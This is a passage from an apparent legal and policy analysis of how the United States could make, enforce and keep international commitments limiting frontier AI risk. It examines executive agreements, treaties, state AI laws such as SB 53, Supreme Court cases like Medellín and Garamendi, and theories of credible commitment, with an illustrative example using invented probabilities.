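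The Paris negotiators designed their agreement to avoid this. Each country chooses its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. Hours before the final session, US officials insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a clause on rich countries' targets, because a binding target might have required the Senate's consent. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, class Paris as a sole executive agreement, though this is debatable because Obama's lawyers could also rely on the 1992 convention and existing statutes. The design let Obama join quickly, but it also made it just as easy for his successor to leave. The first US withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and the country had rejoined by 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The second withdrawal was set for 27 January 2026, according to the United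 Nations' *Paris Agreement* notice (2025).

The Senate's approval has not protected the climate convention either. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), directing agencies to leave 66 international bodies, including the climate convention and the main scientific panel on climate change. Of the 66, 31 are UN entities and 35 are not (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The memorandum cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. According to the United Nations (2026), the withdrawal from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, so the United States is still a party.

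The memorandum defines withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation and funding to the extent the law allows. A president could withdraw from an international AI testing body the same way, by recalling the US experts and stopping payments.

A later president could probably reverse the US exit from the UN climate convention as easily. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a president who took office in January 2029 could rejoin both the convention and the Paris Agreement within about 120 days without a new Senate vote.

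### A promise about biological weapons

Suppose the United States and Britain each promise that no developer in their country will release a model if joint testing finds that it gives serious help in making a biological weapon. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as serious help.

No federal official now has clear power to keep that promise. CAISI could help run the tests but could not stop a release, and export controls would at most block foreign users. The federal ban on biological weapons covers people who knowingly develop an agent for use as a weapon, or who help a foreign state or organisation do so. A company selling a general-purpose model would ordinarily do neither. The FRONTIER Act would help by authorising emergency orders, but Congress has not passed it.

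The commerce secretary could sign a political commitment within weeks, without legislation. If a model failed the tests, officials could ask the developer to hold it back and threaten export controls, as they did after the Fable 5 dispute. A developer that refused could still sell the model to Americans. This president or the next could drop the commitment without notice.

The president, or an official acting for the president, could sign the commitment as a **sole executive agreement**, again without a vote. The agreement would bind the United States internationally until a president ended it, but its constitutional basis would be weak, because the president's own powers do not include regulating what private companies sell at home. It would not give officials any new power over the developer either. If a company released the model anyway, the United States could be in breach of international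 law with no clear means of stopping the company.

A careful president would promise only what the executive controls, such as running the tests and sharing the results, and would ask Congress for the ban. In 2020 the Trump administration went further. Its agreement settling terrorism claims against Sudan committed the United States to pass a law restoring Sudan's legal immunity (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2020, *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*). Congress passed a law that December, but it might not be so cooperative over AI.

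The president could sign the commitment as a **congressional-executive agreement**, and Congress could approve it and ban the release of dangerous models in the same act. Doing both at once would avoid a delay like the 18 months between ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention and passing the law that implemented it. Unless Congress set up a special procedure, as it has for trade deals, the act would need 60 votes in the Senate. Once it passed, the Commerce Department could order a developer to withhold a model and ask a court to enforce the order.

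The methyl bromide case suggests that Congress should have a US official formally adopt each joint finding, because a court might not treat the finding itself as law. A developer could still challenge the official's order, for instance by arguing that a ban on publishing a model's weights violates the First Amendment. The agreement would not defeat that argument, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights.

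If the commitment were a treaty, the president would sign it, and 67 senators would have to consent if all 100 voted. Both houses would then have to pass much the same act as the one described above, so the Senate could approve the treaty and Congress could still fail to pass the law needed to carry it out. The treaty would give officials no more power over a developer than the congressional-executive agreement would.

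The treaty process might make a commitment more durable. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) found that treaties last longer than congressional-executive agreements. This does not prove that the Senate's vote makes them last, because presidents may choose the treaty process for promises that already have lasting support. Still, 67 Senate votes would be good evidence to a foreign government that both parties support the commitment.

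Under either form of agreement that Congress approves, a later president could probably give notice and withdraw without Congress's consent. The ban on dangerous releases would remain in force until Congress repealed it, but only if Congress had drafted it carefully. If the act covered only models that had failed joint testing, a president could end the joint tests, and the ban would then not apply to any new models. Congress could prevent this by letting CAISI find that a model had failed without Britain's involvement. It could also let state attorneys general enforce the ban, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have done for its own rules, so that a president could not ignore it.

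## What states can do, and be stopped from doing, in foreign affairs

State officials can help the United States keep a promise to another country, or cause it to break one. International law holds a country responsible for the acts of its states and provinces, and a government cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own constitution. In the 1990s Massachusetts refused to buy from most companies that did business in Burma. The European Union and Japan objected by bringing a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the United States, not Massachusetts.

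At home, a president may have no legal power to make a state comply.

### The Mexican prisoners in *Medellín v. Texas*

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969, requires police who detain a foreigner to tell that person of their right to ask their consulate for help. Local police failed to do this for dozens of Mexicans whom state courts later sentenced to death. Mexico sued in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between countries. In its 2004 *Avena* judgment, the ICJ ruled that 51 named Mexicans were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences, even if state rules made it too late to raise the violation.

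In a memorandum of February 2005, President George W. Bush wrote that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision." José Ernesto Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, asked the Texas courts for the review, and they refused.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. The majority accepted that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. But the UN Charter says only that each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions, which the majority read as a promise that Congress and the president would act later. Congress had passed no law to carry out the judgment, and the president could not enforce it alone because only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. Ted Cruz argued the case for Texas and later led the Senate effort to stop states from enforcing AI laws.

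Justice Stevens voted with the majority but urged Texas to grant the review voluntarily, as Oklahoma's governor had in effect done in 2004 by commuting another prisoner's sentence. Texas did not grant it, and Congress did not pass a bill to carry out *Avena*. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, despite a new ICJ order to prevent it. The ICJ ruled the following year that the United States had breached that order. By then, according to the Congressional Research Service, the country had also withdrawn from the protocol that let the ICJ hear such disputes.

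An earlier administration had not claimed the power that Bush claimed. In 1998 the ICJ told the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to delay the execution of a Paraguayan prisoner in Virginia. The secretary of state wrote to Virginia's governor to ask for a delay. The administration told the Supreme Court that the measures at its disposal included "only persuasion", and Virginia executed the prisoner.

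A limit on AI risk need not fail in this way, because Congress could put federal officials in charge of enforcing it against AI developers. Compliance with *Avena* depended on state courts reopening their own cases. If enforcing an AI limit depended on California's attorney general, the president could only try to persuade that official to act.

### The "one voice" cases

Courts have also struck down state laws that interfered with foreign relations even when the United States had made no relevant promise. They usually reason that the nation should speak to other countries with one voice.

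The broadest ruling came in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). An Oregon law let foreigners living abroad inherit property only if their own country let Americans inherit and would not confiscate what the foreign heirs received. To apply the law to heirs in East Germany, Oregon judges had to assess how a communist government treated its citizens. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it had more than an "incidental or indirect" effect on foreign relations, although it conflicted with no federal law or policy. Justice Harlan objected to this reasoning because he thought states could legislate on traditional state subjects, such as inheritance, until the federal government acted. The Court has not struck down another state law on the *Zschernig* theory alone.

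The Court then considered how far the idea extended to trade in two tax cases. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers, which Japan already taxed in full. The Court struck down the county's tax because it risked taxing foreign trade twice and undermined a uniform national policy. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), California calculated a multinational's state tax from its worldwide income. Britain and other countries protested, and presidents had criticised the method. The Court upheld it because Congress knew about the dispute and had not banned the practice. Executive policy statements without the force of law could not change that result.

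In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Congress had acted. Massachusetts passed its Burma law in 1996 to pressure a military government that abused human rights. The law's reach was small, since the state could still buy from a company active in Burma if no other bidder came within 10 percent of its price, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000). But the United States had promised in the WTO to open government purchasing to foreign firms. While negotiating that commitment, it had obtained a letter in which several governors, including Massachusetts's, pledged to comply voluntarily, according to Oxford University Press's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*.

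Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma soon after Massachusetts did. Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, explains why all nine justices found that the federal law preempted the state one:

- Congress had given the president discretion over how much pressure to apply, and Massachusetts had taken some of it away.
- The federal sanctions covered new investment by American companies, while the state also penalised existing business and foreign firms.
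- Congress had told the president to work out a joint strategy with other countries, and the quarrel over the state law was a distraction from that.

Massachusetts and Congress both wanted to improve human rights in Burma, but the state lost the case because its measures were tougher than those Congress had chosen. Spiro notes that Congress could have reversed the result by approving the state measures, since the case depended on what Congress intended.

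*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) extended this reasoning to a policy that Congress had not enacted. European insurers had not paid out on many life insurance policies that Jews bought before and during the Second World War. In 2000 President Clinton signed an executive agreement with Germany that set up a 10 billion Deutschmark fund to compensate victims of German companies. An international commission would handle the insurance claims and negotiate with insurers over what they disclosed. California instead required every insurer in the state to publish details of all policies that it or a related company sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose its licence. A senior Treasury official warned California that this might derail the German agreement.

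The Court ruled 5 to 4 that the president's policy preempted California's law. The agreement with Germany did not mention preemption, and the United States had promised only its "best efforts" to win over state governments. The majority still found a clear conflict because California was using "an iron fist where the President has consistently chosen kid gloves" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues dissented because they were unwilling to infer a ban on state disclosure laws from the agreement.

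### Where *Garamendi* and *Medellín* pull apart

In both cases a president wanted a state to set aside its law for the sake of relations with another country. The president won in 2003 with a policy that the Court inferred partly from officials' letters and testimony, but lost in 2008 with an explicit memorandum issued to carry out obligations under treaties the Senate had approved.

The *Medellín* majority explained the difference by reading *Garamendi* narrowly. Presidents have used executive agreements to settle Americans' claims against foreigners for more than 200 years, and Congress has accepted the practice. No president had previously ordered state courts to reopen criminal cases. The Court called the power to settle claims "narrow and strictly limited" and refused to extend it to such orders.

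Some tension remains. Much of the reasoning in *Garamendi* relies on the president's general responsibility for foreign affairs, which is not limited to claims, and *Medellín* did not overrule *Garamendi*. In a footnote, the *Medellín* majority agreed with the dissenters that a president acting under a ratified treaty must sometimes be able to displace state law. A judge who wanted to uphold an AI agreement against a state could therefore find support in both opinions, although *Medellín* is more recent and more cautious.

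### How the Iran nuclear deal dealt with state sanctions

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a political commitment with no force in US courts, raised the same problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. But between 24 and 30 US states had their own policies against investing public money in companies that did certain kinds of business with Iran, according to *Does the Iran Deal Require the USG to Seek Preemption* (Goldsmith and Mikhail, 2016).

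The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) anticipated that state and local laws could interfere with sanctions relief. In paragraph 25, the United States promised to take "appropriate steps, taking into account all available authorities" if such a law was preventing the promised relief. It also promised to "actively encourage" state and local officials to respect the change in federal policy, but did not promise that they would.

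Ron DeSantis, then a House member, asked Secretary of State John Kerry at a hearing whether the Iran nuclear deal would leave states free to impose sanctions. Kerry said it would, but that the administration would urge states not to interfere. Cruz, by then a senator, encouraged states to keep their sanctions, according to Steptoe's *The JCPOA and State Sanctions Laws Part 2*.

In April 2016 the State Department wrote to the governors and asked them to review their Iran sanctions laws. Greg Abbott (2016), the governor of Texas, replied that the state would keep its sanctions and strengthen them. Two weeks later he wrote to every other governor about the refusal in *Iran Sanctions* (Abbott, 2016).

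The administration had a weak legal position. A 2010 federal statute expressly protected state rules against investing in firms that had put $20 million or more into Iran's energy sector. Many state laws went further, and Goldsmith and Mikhail thought the government could challenge those under *Crosby*. They reasoned that Congress had let the president waive federal sanctions, and state sanctions would undercut the waiver. They doubted *Garamendi* would help. A political commitment can cover any subject, so giving it force over state law would let a president override state law on any subject. The administration does not appear to have sued any state.

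State sanctions did not end the Iran nuclear deal. In paragraph 26 of the deal, only "the U.S. Administration" committed not to reimpose sanctions. President Trump withdrew in 2018 and brought them back. Iran announced the end of the agreement on 18 October 2025, according to doc.surf's *Iran nuclear deal*.

### Could an executive agreement displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act?

Goldsmith and Mikhail's article is the closest published analysis of this question, although it does not discuss AI. A conflict could arise if the president signed a sole executive agreement with China under which the two governments exchanged test results on dangerous AI capabilities and kept them secret. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and a developer could ask a court to rule that the agreement overrides this duty.

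The developer would rely on *Garamendi*, which also concerned a state disclosure law that interfered with a confidential international process. The agreement could include an express preemption clause, and the *Garamendi* majority wrote that such a clause would have made the case "straightforward". The developer could also argue that no single state should be able to upset a national security arrangement with China.

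California would answer that only a *valid* executive agreement can preempt state law. Presidents have long settled wartime claims alone, but they have no similar tradition of regulating how American companies test and sell software, and after *Medellín* a court would probably look for one. California's interest is also stronger than it was in *Garamendi*, where the Court doubted that a law about insurance policies sold in Europe at least 55 years earlier was really meant to protect the state's consumers. SB 53 covers models that Californians use now, made largely by companies based in the state.

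The two sides would also disagree about what Congress wants. Under a framework the Court applied in *Medellín*, a president's power is greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest against its wishes. California would point out that Congress has not preempted state AI laws despite repeated requests from presidents and their allies. The developer would reply that declining to pass a bill counts as silence, and that the *Garamendi* majority refused to treat silence as disapproval.

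California has the better case against an agreement meant to displace all of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The developer's chances would improve if the agreement protected only specific secrets, such as a test method that China had supplied, because the conflict would be clear and the state would lose little. Even then, the developer might not need preemption, since SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect national security. A political commitment would be a much weaker basis for preemption than an executive agreement, for the reason Goldsmith and Mikhail give.

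The legal test would be the same for an agreement with Britain or the European Union, but a conflict might be less likely with partners that favour disclosure. *Zschernig* is unlikely to help a challenger in either case, because the frontier laws do not ask state officials to judge foreign governments. If Congress approved the agreement by statute and included a preemption clause, most of these doubts would disappear.

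### When a stricter state law gets in the way

A state law stricter than a national risk ceiling cannot cause the country to exceed that ceiling. Suppose the United States promises that no model will carry more than a one in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and New York bans any model above one in a million. Every model that New York allows satisfies the national promise. The state law could also help, because it would still apply if federal officials enforced the promise badly.

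Even if a stricter state law does not breach a US commitment, federal law can still preempt it. Massachusetts was stricter than Congress, and California was stricter than President Clinton, yet both states lost in court. If Congress chose a limit to balance safety against economic growth, for example, a court could find that a stricter state law upset that balance. When drafting a statute to implement a risk ceiling, Congress could avoid this by declaring the statute's requirements a federal floor, which would let states set stricter ones.

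International agreements usually contain other duties too, and a state law can obstruct some of those however cautious it is.

| Duty in the agreement | State law that might obstruct it | What could reduce the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risk below a maximum | None, if the state is merely stricter | No change needed |
| Keep another country's test methods secret | A duty to publish risk assessments | The redactions that SB 53 allows |
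| Share company data with foreign inspectors | A privacy or trade-secret law | A federal statute that authorises the transfer |
| Accept an ally's safety tests in place of domestic ones | Illinois's yearly audit | A federal rule that Illinois agrees to recognise |

Data sharing could matter a great deal in an agreement with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, and that each independently verify whether the other complies. A developer that gave inspectors records protected by a state's privacy law might be sued.

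Accepting an ally's tests could be harder still. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, finds that countries and US states disagree on key definitions and on which models to cover. A test based on Britain's definition of a dangerous model might not cover everything an Illinois auditor must check. Illinois can give credit for a federal rule only if that rule requires comparable audits, so a promise to accept British tests would not by itself exempt a developer there.

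Preempting the state laws would remove these obstacles, but it could also remove the only binding rules. Suppose an agreement set a risk ceiling and displaced the state frontier AI laws, but Congress passed nothing to carry it out. The United States would still be obliged to its partners to stay under the ceiling. But California could no longer sue a developer for ignoring the developer's own safety framework, and no federal official would have gained that power. A president who wanted to keep the promise would leave the state laws in force until a federal replacement was ready, or displace only the provisions that obstructed a specific duty under the agreement.

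### What states can agree with other countries

States deal with foreign governments far more than the phrase "one voice" suggests. According to *Foreign Affairs Federalism* (2025), when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian commanders hurried to call the California National Guard, their long-standing training partner.

States may not make treaties, but the Constitution's Compact Clause lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. Read literally, the clause would require consent for almost any agreement. For agreements between US states, however, the Supreme Court requires consent only when the agreement increases the states' power at the expense of the federal government. Most experts think the same test applies to agreements with foreign governments, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade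 Agreement with Quebec*. A stricter reading would put hundreds of existing agreements in doubt.

The main modern test concerned the carbon markets of California and Quebec. Each government caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits, and the two agreed to accept each other's permits. The Trump administration sued in October 2019. In March 2020 a federal judge ruled that the agreement was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. California* (2020) records California's argument that each side remained free to change its own rules and to withdraw.

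The administration also argued that California was undermining the president's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement and seek a better deal. The judge rejected this in July, finding "no concrete evidence" that the carbon market had interfered with negotiations (quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Upholds California’s Coordination with Quebec to Cut Climate Pollution*). The federal government appealed that September, according to Climate Case Chart, but the Biden administration later dropped the appeal. No higher court has therefore reviewed the ruling, and judges elsewhere need not follow it.

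On this reasoning, California could probably agree with Britain to use the same tests for dangerous capabilities, as long as each applied them under its own law and could leave at any time. The agreement would be harder to defend legally if it created a joint body with power to block releases, or if California promised never to repeal SB 53. Those terms would make the agreement more reliable for Britain, but they would make it look like a compact that needed the consent of Congress.

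States can also coordinate without any agreement, by passing matching laws, as California and New York did on frontier AI. On climate, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance in 2017, after President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. About two dozen governors now belong to it. They pledge to cut their states' emissions in line with the Paris goals, but the alliance cannot join the Paris Agreement or punish a member that falls short.

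California has made few promises to foreign governments about AI, although it has formed more than 70 international partnerships since Gavin Newsom took office, by the governor's count (Governor of California, 2026). In August 2025 the state announced a memorandum with Denmark on technology, cybersecurity and the green economy (Governor of California, 2025). Officials expected AI to be one of its main subjects, according to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech* (2025). A memorandum signed with Britain in February 2026 mainly concerns climate change, though its preamble mentions "the responsible advancement of emerging technologies like artificial intelligence" (Governor of California, 2026).

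Neither of California's memoranda appears to set a limit on AI risk or commit the state to enforce one. Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor could let the memoranda lapse. New York does not appear to have made any agreement with a foreign government on frontier AI.

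## Whether divided authority makes a country's promises less believable

A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect a government to keep it even when breaking it becomes tempting. Theorists of bargaining argue that divided authority can help, because a leader whom others can restrain may find it harder to break a promise. A foreign government might still trust the United States less than a country whose leader controls everything, after seeing the governor of Texas refuse a State Department request about Iran sanctions in 2016 and a president leave the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 without anyone's consent.

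### Tying one's own hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a house sale. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than he thinks it is worth, so the seller may as well accept $16,000, and the buyer gains by having limited his own freedom to pay more.

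According to Schelling, US negotiators can gain bargaining power from working under a law that Congress clearly won't change before the talks end, because other governments can see that they are unable to give way. But the talks may reach a stalemate if the other side can't accept the fixed position.

This advantage helps a government refuse a demand. Making a believable promise is a different problem, which Schelling illustrates with a company's legal "right" to be sued. The right is useful to the company because few people would lend it money if they could not take it to court. By the same reasoning, a government's promise is more believable if someone outside the leader's control can enforce it. A federal court or a state attorney general might enforce a limit on AI risk if the limit is in a law they can apply, but they could not enforce a pledge by the president alone.

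Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they are serious. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, the political damage they would suffer at home for not following through, or they can sink costs by spending money at the start, for instance on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders need not bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

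In AI policy, money spent on a testing laboratory is a sunk cost. It shows that the present administration cares enough to pay, but a successor can still close the laboratory. A statute that fines developers ties hands, because a successor would have to get it repealed or visibly stop enforcing it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied Fearon's distinction to international bodies, which may hold governments to a commitment or only serve as a costly signal. If the United States joined an AI testing body, a partner could therefore learn a good deal about the current president but little about the next one.

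How often governments bind themselves is disputed. Reiter (2025) argues in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on credibility, that leaders during the Cold War and since have avoided doing so, keeping their commitments flexible because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. If this is right, other countries should expect any AI agreement to contain exits and exceptions, whatever constitutions the signatories have. The comparison with war is imperfect, because a government can abandon a safety limit more easily than a war. But an AI agreement raises a similar fear of having to obey a limit while a rival ignores it.

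### Getting the promise accepted at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Leaders bargain with each other, and each must then get the result accepted at home. Putnam calls this domestic step ratification, whether it involves a Senate vote or, for example, the cooperation of unions whose members would have to accept lower wages. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would be acceptable at home. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap, and requiring two thirds of the Senate produces a smaller win-set than requiring a simple majority.

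A small win-set can help a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set also makes failure more likely, including what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise and then cannot deliver it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, US negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule that raised the duty on some imports, but Congress never approved the change. In voluntary defection, a leader could keep the promise but chooses not to.

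A president who promised to block dangerous AI models but failed to get a law like the FRONTIER Act through Congress would defect involuntarily. One who had that law but let a favoured company release a dangerous model anyway would defect voluntarily. Both cases would pose the same danger to other countries but require different remedies. Before signing an agreement, a partner can check for the risk of involuntary defection by asking which US official would stop a dangerous release and under which statute.

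Putnam's main example is a promise that the United States kept. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Carter promised to free US oil prices from federal controls by the end of 1980, a step Congress had been blocking since the Nixon administration. West Germany and Japan carried out their own promises to stimulate their economies, more than six months before Carter acted. Carter could easily have reneged then, but in April 1979 he used administrative powers to begin lifting the controls in stages, with the last due to end in October 1981. He lost the 1980 election, and President Reagan removed the remaining controls within days of taking office.

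Putnam attributes the success to a faction in each government that already wanted the policy and used the summit to win the argument at home. One case cannot show how often such promises work, but it does show that a president with a hostile Congress can be a reliable partner on matters the executive controls, especially if the successor wants the same thing.

### Who can block joining, and who can block leaving

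Divided authority could make a country's promises either less or more believable. If more people or bodies hold a veto, a promise is harder to make and carry out, because any of them can block it, but it should also be harder to undo for the same reason.

Several scholars have stressed the second effect. Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, compared Japan and the United States and argued that domestic constraints can hold leaders to the world trade system or NATO even when international pressure does not. Lisa Martin's book on legislatures and international cooperation (2000), reviewed by Alm and Burkhart in *Democratic Commitments*, connects cooperation to the demand for credibility and argues that legislatures can help supply it. On this view, a president who involves Congress acts more slowly but makes commitments that other countries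 are more likely to trust.

The predictions are compatible because they concern different stages, joining a treaty and leaving it. In the United States, different people hold the vetoes at each stage. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can stop the country from joining a treaty, but in practice the president can withdraw from one without the Senate's consent. Divided authority therefore delays US commitments but gives partners little protection against withdrawal.

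A statute is different, because repealing it requires the same steps as passing it. The 60-vote threshold that makes an AI safety law hard to pass in the Senate would also make it hard to repeal. A sunset clause like the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act cancels this advantage, because opponents of the federal duties only have to block their renewal.

US states cannot veto a decision to join or leave an international agreement. They can help or hinder in carrying it out, but Congress can usually override them. In Canada, by contrast, a 1937 court ruling prevents the federal parliament from carrying out a treaty on a subject that belongs to the provinces, so the provinces must pass the necessary laws themselves. A foreign government therefore has more reason to worry about federalism when dealing with Canada than with the United States.

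### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the president promises another country that US developers will stay below some level of risk. The probabilities here are invented and serve only to show how the parts combine.

A pledge by the president alone has a 50% chance of surviving each change of administration, and a statute has a 90% chance. The chance of surviving two changes is 25% for the pledge (0.5 × 0.5) and 81% for the statute (0.9 × 0.9).

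Now suppose that some states have laws at least as strict as the pledge, and that if the pledge lapses, these laws still hold developers to the same conduct with probability 0.6. The pledge lapses with probability 0.75, so the conduct continues with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, nearly three times the 0.25 probability without state laws. But if the pledge lapses, the partner no longer has a US promise that the conduct will continue, even if state laws still require it.

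| Arrangement | Probability that the conduct continues after two changes |
|---|---|
| President's pledge, state laws preempted | 0.25 |
| President's pledge, state laws in force | 0.70 |
| Federal statute, state laws permanently preempted | 0.81 |
| Federal statute as a floor, state laws in force | 0.92 |

Preemption does the most damage when it leaves only a pledge in place of the state laws, lowering the probability from 0.70 to 0.25. Replacing the state laws with a federal statute raises it to 0.81 if the statute has a 0.9 probability of surviving each change. If that survival probability were 0.8, the result would be 0.64, and the partner would have been better off with the pledge and the state laws. The two arrangements are equal when the survival probability is about 0.84.

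The table leaves out the difficulty of passing a statute. Setting state law aside, suppose Congress would pass one with probability 0.3. A president who made no pledge and waited for Congress would give the partner a probability of 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 from the pledge alone. A president who made the pledge and also asked Congress for the statute would raise this to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.42.

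Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 assumes that each new president's decision is independent of the last one's. Using 0.6 throughout assumes that the reason the pledge lapsed has no effect on state law, which is doubtful. A president who drops an AI pledge may also attack the states' laws, as President Trump did after revoking President Biden's order. If that cut the 0.6 to 0.2, the probability that the conduct continues would be 0.40 instead of 0.70. States might also respond by doing more. New York and Illinois both enacted frontier laws after the federal reporting duty ended, and if such responses raised the 0.6 to 0.8, the probability would be 0.85.

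Doubts about whether the United States will keep an agreement can also make its partner less reliable. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. Suppose cooperation is worth 2 units to the partner in each presidential term, while cheating brings 5 units once and ends cooperation for good. Cheating then gains the partner 3 extra units now. If the agreement survives each change of administration with probability *p*, the future cooperation it gives up is worth 2*p*/(1 − *p*). At 0.9 that is 18 units, so the partner complies. At 0.5 it is only 2, so the partner does better by cheating.

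*Credible Commitments and International Cooperation* (Leeds 2000) models when agreements are self-enforcing in this way and when they need extra terms that change the incentives. In the example, a 4-unit penalty for cheating would cut the gain from 5 units to 1, so the partner would comply even at 0.5.

### What happens after a country leaves a treaty

Little direct evidence exists on whether divided governments are less believable, but there is good evidence on the harm done by broken commitments. Schmidt (2023) notes in *Damaged Relations* that scholars have disagreed about whether leaving a treaty affects later cooperation at all. Leaving may give a country a bad reputation with everyone, or the country's interests may have already changed, so that leaving makes no further difference.

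Schmidt tested this with 2,579 multilateral treaties that governments registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. Countries ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally only 572 times. Because one exit can prompt others, Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave. For each case, Schmidt counted how often other countries ratified treaties that the leaver already belonged to, and compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it, before and after the exit.

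In the seven years after an exit, the members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the country that left, relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The outsiders' behaviour did not change, which counts against the idea that a country has a single worldwide reputation. Schmidt found no drop when he repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, so the decline does not seem to have begun before the exit.

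The effect also depended on the treaty's subject. Leaving an environmental or human rights treaty reduced cooperation only on the same subject, while leaving an economic or security treaty reduced it on other subjects too. On this evidence, the US exits from the Paris Agreement are a weak reason to expect other countries to refuse an AI agreement. If the United States left an AI agreement that its partners regarded as part of their security, it could lose cooperation on other subjects as well. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the estimate for economic and security treaties is based mostly on economic ones.

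The study's data also end before the Paris exits and exclude political commitments and countries that stayed in a treaty but ignored it. The study does not compare federal countries with unitary ones, where the national government holds all final authority.

Reactions to the US withdrawals of January 2026 only loosely match Schmidt's account. Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments* reports that Germany's environment minister called the exit from the UN climate convention expected but disappointing, and said that other countries had formed new alliances on carbon markets. That sounds more like working around the United States than punishing it. The Nation (2026) criticised the simultaneous withdrawal from a forum on cybersecurity expertise, arguing that separate talks with each country are inefficient and prone to misunderstanding.

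Other research compares types of government. Leeds (1999) argued in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* that leaders under different institutions differ in how credibly they can commit, and that this affects whether pairs of countries cooperate. Later studies have disagreed about whether democracies keep their commitments better. Even a clear answer would not settle whether divided authority matters, because democracies divide authority differently. In Britain, one parliamentary majority can usually change any law, while in the United States the same change might need the cooperation of both chambers of Congress, the president and several states.

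Researchers have also looked for audience costs in survey experiments. A typical experiment asks some people to judge a president who threatened to use force and then backed down, and others to judge a president who stayed out of the crisis. People tend to think worse of the one who backed down. But reactions to an imaginary crisis don't show how people would vote, and real cases are hard to study because leaders avoid giving their word when they expect to be punished for breaking it. A promise about testing AI models would probably attract less attention than a threat of war.

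### Is federalism really the problem?

Some well-known cases suggest that federalism is not the main reason countries break promises. If it were, unitary countries should break fewer promises than federal ones, and US states should often be responsible when the United States breaks its own.

| Commitment | Country | Outcome | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the American Selling Price, 1960s | United States | Not carried out | Congress |
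| NATO's agreement on the status of forces | France, unitary | Left in 1966 | The national government |
| Limit textile exports, 1969–71 | Japan, unitary | The prime minister could not deliver | Domestic opponents |
| Free oil prices, 1978 | United States | Kept | The president |
| Review the Mexican prisoners' cases, 2004 | United States | Largely not carried out | Texas and other states, after Congress did not act |
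| Paris Agreement | United States | Left twice | A president from the other party |
| Membership of the European Union | Britain, unitary | Voted to leave in 2016 | Voters in a referendum |

These cases are illustrations, so they cannot show how often each cause operates. But states determined the outcome in only one, where the promise depended on state courts. Three of the commitments failed or ended in unitary countries, including Japan, where the prime minister could not deliver what had been promised.

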